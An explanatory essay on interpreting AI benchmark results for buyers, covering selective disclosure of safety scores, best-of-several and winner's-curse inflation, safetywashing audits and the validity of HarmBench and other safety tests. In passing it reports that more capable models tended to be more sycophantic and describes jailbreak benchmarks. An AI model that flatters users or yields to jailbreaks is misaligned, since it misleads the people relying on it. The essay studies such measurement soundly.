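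Researchers disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to a normal assumption in conversation, that whatever people are told is relevant. On this view, a buyer might reasonably suppose that a developer had a reason for putting a mathematics score beside a safety result. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* also challenges the usual view that people combine evidence badly. The researchers used simple visual stimuli and asked participants to judge likelihood ratios, so they could check each judgment separately.

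Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that the extra details change how well a person seems to fit a category. Details that don't fit the category weaken the prediction, but typical ones can strengthen it. If this is right, a high mathematics score could make the poor safety result less worrying to a buyer who thinks of dangerous software as badly made, but more worrying to one who thinks of dangerous AI as extremely clever.

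Hsee and colleagues found that specifications influenced which product people chose more than how much they liked it. An organization that buys a model for its score may therefore find that its staff are no happier with it than with another. Staff might complain about poor answers, but they may not notice a rare and dangerous fault.

### When carry-over is reasonable

Spillover can be reasonable. Models that are good at one kind of question are often good at others, because a larger model or better training can improve many skills at once. Vafa and colleagues note that someone with beliefs about how a model's answers to different questions are related could use Bayes' rule to generalize from one to another.

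Suppose a user thinks that an unfamiliar AI is equally likely to be a strong model, which gets 80% of answers right on any task, or a weak one, which gets 50% right. She therefore expects 65% accuracy on any task. She then sees it answer nine out of ten picture questions correctly, which a strong model is about 27 times as likely to do as a weak one. The chance that it is strong rises to 96%, and she should now expect 79% accuracy in grammar, even though she hasn't seen it do any grammar tasks.

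The carry-over in this example is 14 points, well above the 5 points implied by the random task order in the 2026 experiment. Biswas and colleagues treated any carry-over as irrational, but participants could not have known at first that the assistant's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in the next. Carry-over was less reasonable by the third task, after participants had seen the assistant's accuracy change between the first two.

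The same argument doesn't automatically extend to safety. Before lowering her estimate of how likely a model is to have a fault such as going along with a mistaken dose, the user would need evidence that strong models have that fault less often, not just that they are better at grammar. Researchers can look for such evidence by comparing capability and safety scores across many models.

People seem to carry over impressions of bad behaviour from one AI to others. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) in which participants who saw one AI act harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. This effect was stronger for AIs than for humans. The other three AI experiments concerned performance, and none of the four tested whether a good mathematics score makes people expect better conduct.

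The Biswas, Kelly and Vafa teams all recruited members of the public online, not professional evaluators or buyers. Kelly and colleagues call for studies of experts who regularly work with an AI. Such experts may know better which tests are relevant to which faults, but knowledge of AI doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In the 2026 experiment, participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire began each task expecting more of the assistant. The spillover was almost unchanged when the researchers adjusted for literacy, but this doesn't show whether the more literate participants were less prone to it.

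## What developers publish at launch and what they leave out

In those experiments, researchers decided which results people saw. Buyers mostly see the results a model's developer chooses to publish, and developers publish much more about capability than about safety.

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index statistical report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has two tables showing which benchmark results developers reported for seven models released in 2025. One table covers nine capability benchmarks, including MMLU, AIME questions and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The other covers nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks, including BBQ, which tests for social bias, and StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model gives useful help with forbidden requests when users try to trick it.

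| Model | Capability results (out of 9) | Safety and responsible-AI results (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks, according to the chapter's text and table. The table shows that no other model has results on more than one.

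The capability table has more gaps than the chapter's summary suggests. Stanford HAI writes that almost all frontier developers report capability results, and six of the seven models do have at least one, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 24 of the 36 results. Grok 4.1 has no results in the capability table or the safety table, so its empty safety column doesn't show that xAI was more reluctant to publish safety results than capability results.

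A buyer choosing between GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 could compare all three on at least six of the capability benchmarks, but couldn't compare any two of them on a safety benchmark from the list. Gemini 3 had no results on the safety benchmarks, and GPT-5.2's only result was for StrongREJECT, which nobody else reported.

A developer may have tested a model for safety even where this table has an empty cell. Stanford HAI says that large developers run internal evaluations, red teaming and alignment tests, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new system's tests and safeguards, can include many pages on safety and still leave the model's row blank. The blanks also depend on which nine benchmarks the chapter's writers chose. Some safety properties are hard to put on a common scale, because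 a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic.

Even among the five published results, only some are evidence about how a model behaves. The five include Cybench, a set of hacking exercises on which a high score shows that a model could be more useful to an attacker, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Benchmarks sold as safety tests may also not measure safety. The tables cover only models from 2025, so they don't show how much developers have published with later ones.

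### Developers' reports and outside evaluations

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They looked for seven topics rather than for particular benchmarks. The topics were bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

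Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. It got 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 for a vague remark such as "We check for X", 2 for a benchmark result with little context, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand how the developer got the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

The way the researchers found their sources explains part of this gap. They searched for outside papers topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so each paper was chosen because it studied a given topic, such as bias. They included a developer's release report because it accompanied a model, and gave it a 0 for every topic it left out. The comparison shows that people who set out to study a topic describe their results in detail, while developers seldom do. Outsiders concentrated on popular models from the United States and China,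 so the comparison isn't evidence that they have examined every model on every topic.

The marks also measure how much a report discloses, not whether the results are good or the test is sound. A developer could earn a 3 by thoroughly describing a badly designed bias test.

A buyer who wants to know whether Google or Anthropic is more open about risk would get opposite answers from the paper's main comparison and Stanford HAI's safety table. Google had the highest average of the 16 developers in the paper's comparison, at 1.30, while Anthropic averaged 0.51. In the safety table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has the most results and Google's Gemini 3 has none. The findings are compatible because Google's average also covers older models and includes subjects such as energy use.

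Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined, especially on bias and environmental impact. Meta described its bias tests well for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. The average score for environmental reporting was 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for 11 models released in the same quarter of 2025. The trend for bias is less steady, since the average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the data. With so few models in each quarter, a couple of careful reports can change the average a lot. Stanford HAI reports a similar decline on a separate index of how much AI companies disclose, where the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

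The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything" about the environment. Another said that "we downplay" bias because of the political climate. Often, nobody had a reliable method for evaluating privacy or the treatment of data workers. Sensitive content got the most attention because companies fear being embarrassed by a model that produces hate speech. One interviewee said that evaluations often happen only when they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation.

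The ten interviews show that developers leave results out for different reasons, but ten is too few to show how common each reason is. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing models for bias or hate speech themselves, but they depend on the company to disclose how much electricity a training run used or what it paid its moderators.

These low marks provide little evidence about tests for the most dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations that developers ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, organizations that test advanced models, because those evaluations cover subjects such as biological weapons.

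### Why silence might be bad news

A buyer who finds no safety score has to judge why it is missing. The gap should raise the buyer's estimate of the risk if developers hide bad results, but it may be no evidence of risk if nobody has run the test.

Economists have a well-known argument for assuming the worst about a developer that stays silent. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest, and each can publish its score or stay silent. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which. At first they assume that a silent developer has the average score of 3.

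In a simple example, five developers have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers assume that a developer that doesn't publish has the average score of all those that don't. If none published, buyers would assume each had a 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The remaining three average 2, so once buyers realize this, the developer with a 3 publishes too. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 also publishes. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score.

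Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI models, every developer except the worst would want to publish safety scores, even without a law requiring it. The nearly empty safety table shows that unravelling hasn't happened for these benchmarks, and the argument's assumptions suggest several reasons why.

The argument that all but the least safe developer will publish assumes that publishing does them little harm. Suppose three developers have safety scores of 1, 2 and 3, and buyers assume that a silent developer has the average score of the silent group. Suppose also that publishing does a developer as much harm as looking 0.6 points less safe, perhaps because journalists will quote the worst examples. The developer with a 3 still publishes, because it gains a full point over the silent average of 2. The average for the other two is then 1.5, so the developer with a 2 would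 gain only half a point by publishing and stays silent. Buyers then can't tell it from the developer with a 1.

Buyers must also be able to verify a score, since otherwise even the worst developer could claim a high one. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark, although the result may vary with the harness (the software around the model during the test). Outsiders usually can't repeat a developer's internal tests, which may make up most of its safety work.

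The assumption that fits AI worst is that every developer has a score and buyers know this. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test of a product is occasionally inconclusive. The seller reports a result that shows high quality and withholds one that shows low quality. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one, so some information stays hidden even when they reason perfectly.

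The five-point scale shows how much this can help an unsafe developer. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each level of safety, and only one of each pair has run the test. The five who haven't run it have no score to publish, and their average safety level is 3. If the tested developers at levels 1 and 2 also stay silent, the average for the seven silent developers is about 2.6. Those two benefit from staying silent, while tested developers at level 3 or above do better by publishing. Buyers who reason correctly will therefore rate every silent developer at about 2.6, including those at level 1.

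### How much a missing score should count

A missing score is more informative when most other developers have published theirs. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(fault | no score) = P(no score | fault) × P(fault) / P(no score)

The first term on the right is at most 1, which it reaches when every faulty model lacks a score. So the probability that a model without a score is faulty is at most the original probability of a fault divided by the share of all models without a score.

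Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is easy to trick into helping with forbidden requests, and the developer hasn't published a StrongREJECT result. Six of the seven models in Stanford HAI's table lack one. If that share is typical, the missing result can raise the buyer's estimate to at most 10% ÷ (6/7), or about 12%. If only one in seven models lacked a result, the estimate could rise as high as 70%. Both limits assume that every easily tricked model lacks a score, and seven models are too few to give a reliable share, but the difference is large enough to matter.

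An empty cell in this table is thus weak evidence of a hidden failure, but it would be stronger evidence if publication became normal. A buyer can also make a missing score more informative by asking every supplier for the same result. If competitors provide it, a supplier that declines can no longer explain its refusal by saying that nobody publishes the score. It may still have another reason, such as confidentiality, and the buyer can ask what it is.

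Few buyers seem to ask for what developers leave out, since techUK's participants rarely saw them request even a model card. Unravelling, the process by which developers disclose one after another, depends on buyers thinking less of a developer that stays silent. A developer therefore gains nothing by publishing the missing information if its customers don't notice that it's missing.

### Readers who trust silence too much

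Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it. The other player then acted, knowing either the information or only that the first player had withheld it.

The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many of the receiving players were not sceptical enough when they heard nothing, unless they had repeated feedback, which would let them see that withheld news tends to be bad.

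Suppose buyers always treat a silent developer as a 2.5 on the five-point scale. Developers that score 3, 4 or 5 publish, while those that score 1 or 2 stay silent. The silent developers' true average is 1.5, so buyers overestimate their safety by one point on average. Disclosure stops there because the developer with a 2 would look worse if it published.

Buyers of AI models get little of the feedback that might correct this. They seldom learn what a missing score would have been, and a rare fault may not show up until long after they have signed the contract. Their problem is also harder than the players' in the game, because they often don't know whether a score exists. But a purchasing department with a large contract at stake can consider the question more carefully than someone playing a laboratory game, and it can ask the supplier directly. The experiment is good evidence that people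 tend to trust silence too much, but not of how large the error is among professional buyers.

### Publishing the best of several results

Developers can withhold bad results without readers noticing. If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, the results table still looks complete.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the operators of Chatbot Arena had let a few developers test many versions of their models privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. The study used records of about two million of the site's contests between pairs of models, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site.

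A developer can raise its published score without improving its model by testing several versions and reporting only the highest result. Suppose every version has a true score of 80, but luck makes each test come out at 78, 80 or 82 with equal probability. A developer that tests one version will report 80 on average. If it tests three and publishes the highest score, the average rises to 81.3, because at least one of the three will reach 82 about 70% of the time. With 27 versions, it is almost certain to report 82.

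In reality some versions are better than others, so a developer that picks the highest scorer may also be picking a better model. This isn't misleading if the published score comes from a new test. In the example, a new test of the chosen version would bring its average back to 80. The score is inflated only when it includes the lucky votes that led the developer to choose that version.

Private testing can also help a developer learn what the site's users like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with openly available weights received less than a third between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model really had become better at winning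 such contests, but this gives a buyer little reason to expect the same improvement on other work, and even less reason to expect safer behaviour.

The researchers had an interest in the outcome. Several worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they began investigating when one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests. They disclose this in the paper. They raised the matter in November 2024 with the site's operators, who published a policy in December promising to show models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues say they continued to see differences. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out an unfinished model without revealing its identity. They want the site to limit private versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

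Koyejo co-wrote this paper, the study of social impact reports and the 2024 interview study of people who use benchmarks, so these studies aren't fully independent of one another. But the reported number of private versions and the arithmetic of choosing the highest score don't depend on anyone's opinion of benchmarks.

### The winner's curse

A leaderboard can exaggerate the best score even if every developer submits only one model and publishes the result. If the three versions in the example were equally good models from three rival companies, the top score would still average 81.3, because the luckiest model would rank first. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the value of the prize.

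Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on real leaderboards ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). They treated the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger set of possible questions and asked how the ranking might have looked with a different sample. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. The researchers repeatedly drew a smaller set of 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the models again each time. They then compared the winner's score on the smaller set with the same model's score on all 500 tasks:

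estimated inflation = √(268/500) × average of (winner's score on the smaller set − its score on all 500)

The square root corrects for the greater effect of luck in a smaller set. The standard version of the method, which draws 500 tasks each time, would be simpler, but it can fail when the top models are nearly tied, which is when the winner's curse is strongest.

Two of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified shared first place with 79.2%. The correction lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. Xu and colleagues placed 13 entries in a leading group that the test couldn't reliably rank. The two leaders each had only about a 30% chance of coming first in a new draw, compared with 26% for the third-place entry.

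Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and in 12 of them more than one model belonged to the leading group. To check the method, the researchers used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to score it again. The winner's original score was wrong by an average of 2.38 points, and the corrected score by 0.73. Halving the inflation in the winner's score requires four times as many tasks.

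The correction removes only the luck that comes from the choice of tasks. It doesn't account for questions that leaked into a model's training data or for developers who tuned their models to the test. With the correction, buyers can treat the 13 leading entries as tied and choose among them by price or safety evidence, instead of rejecting 12 of them over a difference that may be luck.

The same selection could do more harm with a safety score. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model on 500 harmful requests, and each version has a true failure rate of 2%. Each would fail about 10 times on average, but the best of the five would typically fail only six or seven times. The developer could then publish a failure rate of 1.3%, even though the released model would still fail 2% of the time in use.

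## Two audits of benchmarks that claim to measure safety

The developer in that example at least tested how often a model complies with harmful requests, as it claimed to. A safety benchmark that mostly measures capability encourages safetywashing, because training a larger model raises the score even if the developer does no safety work.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated which benchmarks leave room for safetywashing. They compared how models rank on each safety benchmark with how the same models rank on general capability. Their main results come from 26 open-weight chat models from 2023 or early 2024. Developers have since released far stronger models, so the figures may not hold for today's.

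### Measuring the overlap with capability

The researchers began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others. Then they used principal component analysis, which looks for the weights that spread the models out as far as possible when each model's weighted scores are added up:

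capability score = w₁ × (rescaled score on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (rescaled score on benchmark 12)

The score gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with most of the others. For the chat models, it accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so a model that was good at one of the 12 benchmarks was usually good at the rest. Scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

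The last step was to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues call this figure the capabilities correlation. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, so a negative figure means that more capable models did worse.

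| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is right in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful help | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
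| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

MMLU had a correlation of 83.2% with the study's general capability score, which was calculated partly from MMLU results. The correlation for ETHICS, which is supposed to measure something else, was almost as high. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with the capability score.

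The split among the ethics tests follows the difference between capability and propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize the right thing to do, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it does. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction but warn against using it to predict a benchmark's result. The warning is justified, because equally plausible arguments about resistance to attack were wrong for some tests. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE and adds typos and misleading changes designed to fool a model. Its scores had a 65.5% correlation with general skill, compared with 61.7% for the original questions, so the attacks did not separate robustness from general skill.

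The sycophancy result applies to the hospital described earlier, which feared that a model would go along with a doctor's mistaken dose. Among these 26 models, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic, so a high capability score would have been a reason for the hospital to worry slightly more, rather than a reassurance.

With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40%, the researchers' cutoff for a low correlation, could come from a true correlation anywhere between about zero and 70%, by the usual approximation. TruthfulQA's 81% is more reliable, since the true correlation would probably still be above 60%. The uncertainty is greater than this in both cases, because the approximation treats the models as independent and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

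### Two ways to score the same property

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence each, about 70 of them will be right. This matters for safety because a doctor can double-check the answers a model gives with low confidence. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration on the same models and questions, and found that one correlated strongly with accuracy on MMLU (95.5%) and the other only weakly (20.1%).

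The first measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here means the share of right answers among those given with the same confidence. The second measure, root-mean-square calibration error, is the square root of the first part. The other part is unrelated to confidence and shrinks as a model gets more answers right, provided the model is right more than half the time.

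A hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 99% confidence has a calibration error of 9 percentage points and a Brier score of 0.098. Another that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. Lower is better on both measures, so a buyer who looked at the Brier scores would conclude that the overconfident model is much better calibrated.

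The Brier score is a reasonable way to compare two methods of calibrating the same model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same under both. It misleads people who use it to compare different models, as buyers do.

### The easy half of a bias test

BBQ tests for social bias by asking questions about short stories involving people from different groups. In one half, the story leaves out the information needed to answer the question. It might mention an older man and a younger man setting up a phone, then ask which of them is bad with technology. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the older man is relying on a stereotype. The other half, BBQ Disambiguated, adds the missing fact, so the model only has to read the story properly.

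The ambiguous half of BBQ had a capabilities correlation of −37.3%, and the disambiguated half 76.8%. According to Ren and colleagues, BBQ's makers clearly presented the disambiguated half as a contrast to the ambiguous one. Google DeepMind nevertheless included the disambiguated half among the safety results for Gemma, its family of open models, and reported higher performance. The researchers conclude that instructions from a benchmark's makers do little to control how developers use it, and that developers should avoid safety benchmarks whose scores rise with capability.

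A much larger study suggests that the problem persists in newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what they claim to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial models, so a buyer who sees one bias score in a launch table may be seeing another measure of reasoning.

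### Objections to the capabilities correlation

A benchmark can track capability and still measure something real. A model that knows more will repeat fewer myths, so its users will read fewer false statements, whether or not anyone meant the improvement as safety work. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they want safety researchers to work on problems that making models larger won't solve, and they think safety research doesn't deserve credit for the rest.

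This is good advice for a researcher, but a buyer like the hospital needs to know how much the score adds to what the capability scores already show. It doesn't matter to the hospital whether a model became more truthful through safety research or through a bigger training run. A correlation of 81% leaves about a third of the variation in TruthfulQA rankings unexplained (1 − 0.81² is 0.34), so two equally capable models can still differ in truthfulness, and the benchmark may help to choose between them. But when the hospital compares a small model with a large one, it mostly learns from TruthfulQA which one is more capable.

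In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), a reader called shash42 pointed out that newer models may have had both more training and more safety work. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if capability had no effect on safety, and the correlation would reflect the history of AI rather than a property of the benchmark. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by including more models with heavy safety training.

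The co-author who posts as adamk agreed that the correlation doesn't show a cause and depends on which models are included. He suggested calculating it among models made in the same way. The original study has some evidence of this kind in its results for base models, which developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants. Much of a model's safety training happens in that later stage. Among base models, the correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and −65.6% for the sycophancy test, so extra safety training in the stronger chat models can't be the whole explanation for either result.

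Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked about the size of the gains. A correlation between rankings ignores how far apart the scores are. If three models of increasing capability score 90.1%, 90.2% and 90.3% on a safety benchmark, the correlation is 100%, but no developer could present a 0.1-point gain as major progress. Adamk agreed that such a benchmark is less open to safetywashing, since a technique that really improved safety could still produce a noticeably larger gain.

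A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that scored models by tossing coins would also have a correlation near zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses their data to check whether the benchmarks that don't correlate with capability agree with one another. They mostly don't, except for three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. So even the benchmarks that don't track capability don't measure a single quality that could be called safety.

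A strongly negative correlation also means that a benchmark is closely related to capability. WMDP's correlation with capability, at −87.5%, is stronger than that of ETHICS. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because a developer that makes its model more capable will see its WMDP score get worse. That is right for their purpose, but for a reader estimating the danger of misuse, it matters that ordinary capability scores were very informative about WMDP scores.

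### Results for newer models

Later studies have looked at the same question with newer models and different methods. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, come closest to repeating the analysis. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with MMLU and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

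One of the four, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each was safe. Its usual score is F1, which rewards a model for catching unsafe records without raising too many false alarms. F1 had a 76% correlation with MMLU, while the share of safe records that a model correctly recognized had a correlation of only 16%. As with calibration, whether the same answers appear to measure capability depends on how they are scored.

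The F1 score has a worse fault. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, gets:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

A buyer choosing by F1 would rank five of the 21 models with usable results below a program that labels every record unsafe, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The study also shows that correlations from a small group of models can easily be misleading. MMLU's correlation with the share of safe records recognized was 85% among the first nine models but 16% among 20. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other among seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but this pattern disappeared among 18. Ren and colleagues used more models, but their weaker correlations deserve similar caution.

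*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how models tend to behave as agents, reports a correlation of only about 10% between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). A buyer who knew only the rating would have learned almost nothing about the model's propensities. This fits the 2024 finding that scores on propensity tests don't rise with capability. Neither study supports the specific figures from 2024, and the −66.8% for sycophancy could easily differ now. Adamk and colleagues expected such changes, because TruthfulQA scores had followed capability less closely among weaker models.

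### Whether HarmBench measures one trait

HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help, did well in the first audit. Ren and colleagues, who include several of HarmBench's makers, used it for their three jailbreak tests, which had correlations with capability between −28% and −43%. HarmBench does not simply track capability, but it may still not measure any one thing.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether HarmBench measures harmful refusal, a general tendency to turn down dangerous requests. They used a strict definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test measures a trait only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. If harmful refusal exists and determines HarmBench scores, a model with a higher score should refuse more consistently.

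Their data came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford that tests models on five benchmarks. Two language models judge each answer on a five-point scale. The researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark. This gave them pass-or-fail results for 81 models on 398 requests. Of these requests, 199 ask directly for harmful help, 99 ask for it within a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text, such as a passage from a book.

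The first test used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the chance that a model passes an item depends on a single trait:

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is how strongly the model tends to refuse, b is how hard the request is to refuse, and a is how sharply the item separates models with different tendencies. σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If θ equals b, the chance of a pass is 50%. If a is 2 and θ is one unit above b, the chance is 88%.

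To allow for more than one trait, the researchers gave each model several values of θ. Their preferred version has three, one each for direct requests, requests in a scenario and copyright requests. They hid a random fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual result, so a lower score is better.

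| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the true result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, basic form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, best form | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-trait version beat the best single-trait version, which gives each item its own minimum chance of a pass, in all five splits. The basic single-trait version would be a poor comparison because it did worse than an even simpler one, which suggests that it fitted badly. A seven-trait version, with one trait for each subject such as cybercrime or harassment, was more complicated and practically no better than the three-trait version.

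The tendencies to refuse direct requests and requests in a scenario had a correlation of 0.785 with each other, but only 0.451 and 0.603 with the tendency to refuse copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues sensibly attribute this to the fact that whether a model reproduces a passage depends mostly on whether it memorized it. A model that wasn't trained on the book will pass even if it doesn't refuse.

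The researchers then removed the copyright requests and tested whether two traits predicted responses to the remaining 298 better than one did. Two traits still predicted better in every split, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from about 75% to 76%. The researchers say this doesn't by itself establish two distinct traits. The case against a single trait seems strong for HarmBench as a whole but weak without the copyright requests. For many buyers, a score on the other 298 might be close enough to a measure of one tendency.

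### Comparing developers with the same score

The second test compared developers. If one trait explains every result, two models with equally strong tendencies to refuse should have the same chance of passing any given request, whoever made them. Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency and compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 inside each band. With 398 requests to check, some differences will appear by chance, so they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developers didn't differ. They flagged a request only if its gap was larger than the largest gap in most of the simulated sets.

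The auditors flagged 13 requests. When they matched the models separately on each of the three types of request, only one was still flagged. A school exam shows how this can happen. Two students with the same total in mathematics and French may do very differently on a French question, because one earned most of her marks in mathematics. The question isn't unfair to her, but the total was the wrong basis for comparing the two. Matching students on their French marks alone should remove the difference.

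This evidence is weaker than that from the first test. Thirteen flags out of 398 is about 3%, and comparing 21 models with 11 could miss many real differences. Models from one developer also share training methods, so they aren't independent. The method may partly explain the drop to a single flag, since a separate mark for each type of request can absorb a real difference between the developers. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse in the same way.

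The whole audit depends on HELM's scoring of HarmBench, which uses two language models as judges. HarmBench's original classifier might have produced a different pattern. Google funded the work and three of the co-authors work there, though none of the comparisons between developers involved Google's models.

### What an average hides

The verdict matters in practice because the HarmBench score adds different behaviours together. Suppose one model passes all 100 copyright requests and 167 of the other 298, while a second passes none of the copyright requests and 267 of the others. Both score 67%, the average for HELM's models. But the first helped with 131 requests for things like cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and the second with 31. A buyer worried about dangerous help should strongly prefer the second model, while one worried about lawsuits from publishers should prefer the first.

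HELM Safety then averages HarmBench with four other benchmarks. Three of these also present models with harmful requests, but almost every model passes almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. If two models are 30 points apart on HarmBench and equal on everything else, an equally weighted average of the five puts them only 6 points apart. The three easy benchmarks therefore make the leading models look more alike than they are, though they can still reveal a weak model or one whose safety training a company has damaged by retraining it.

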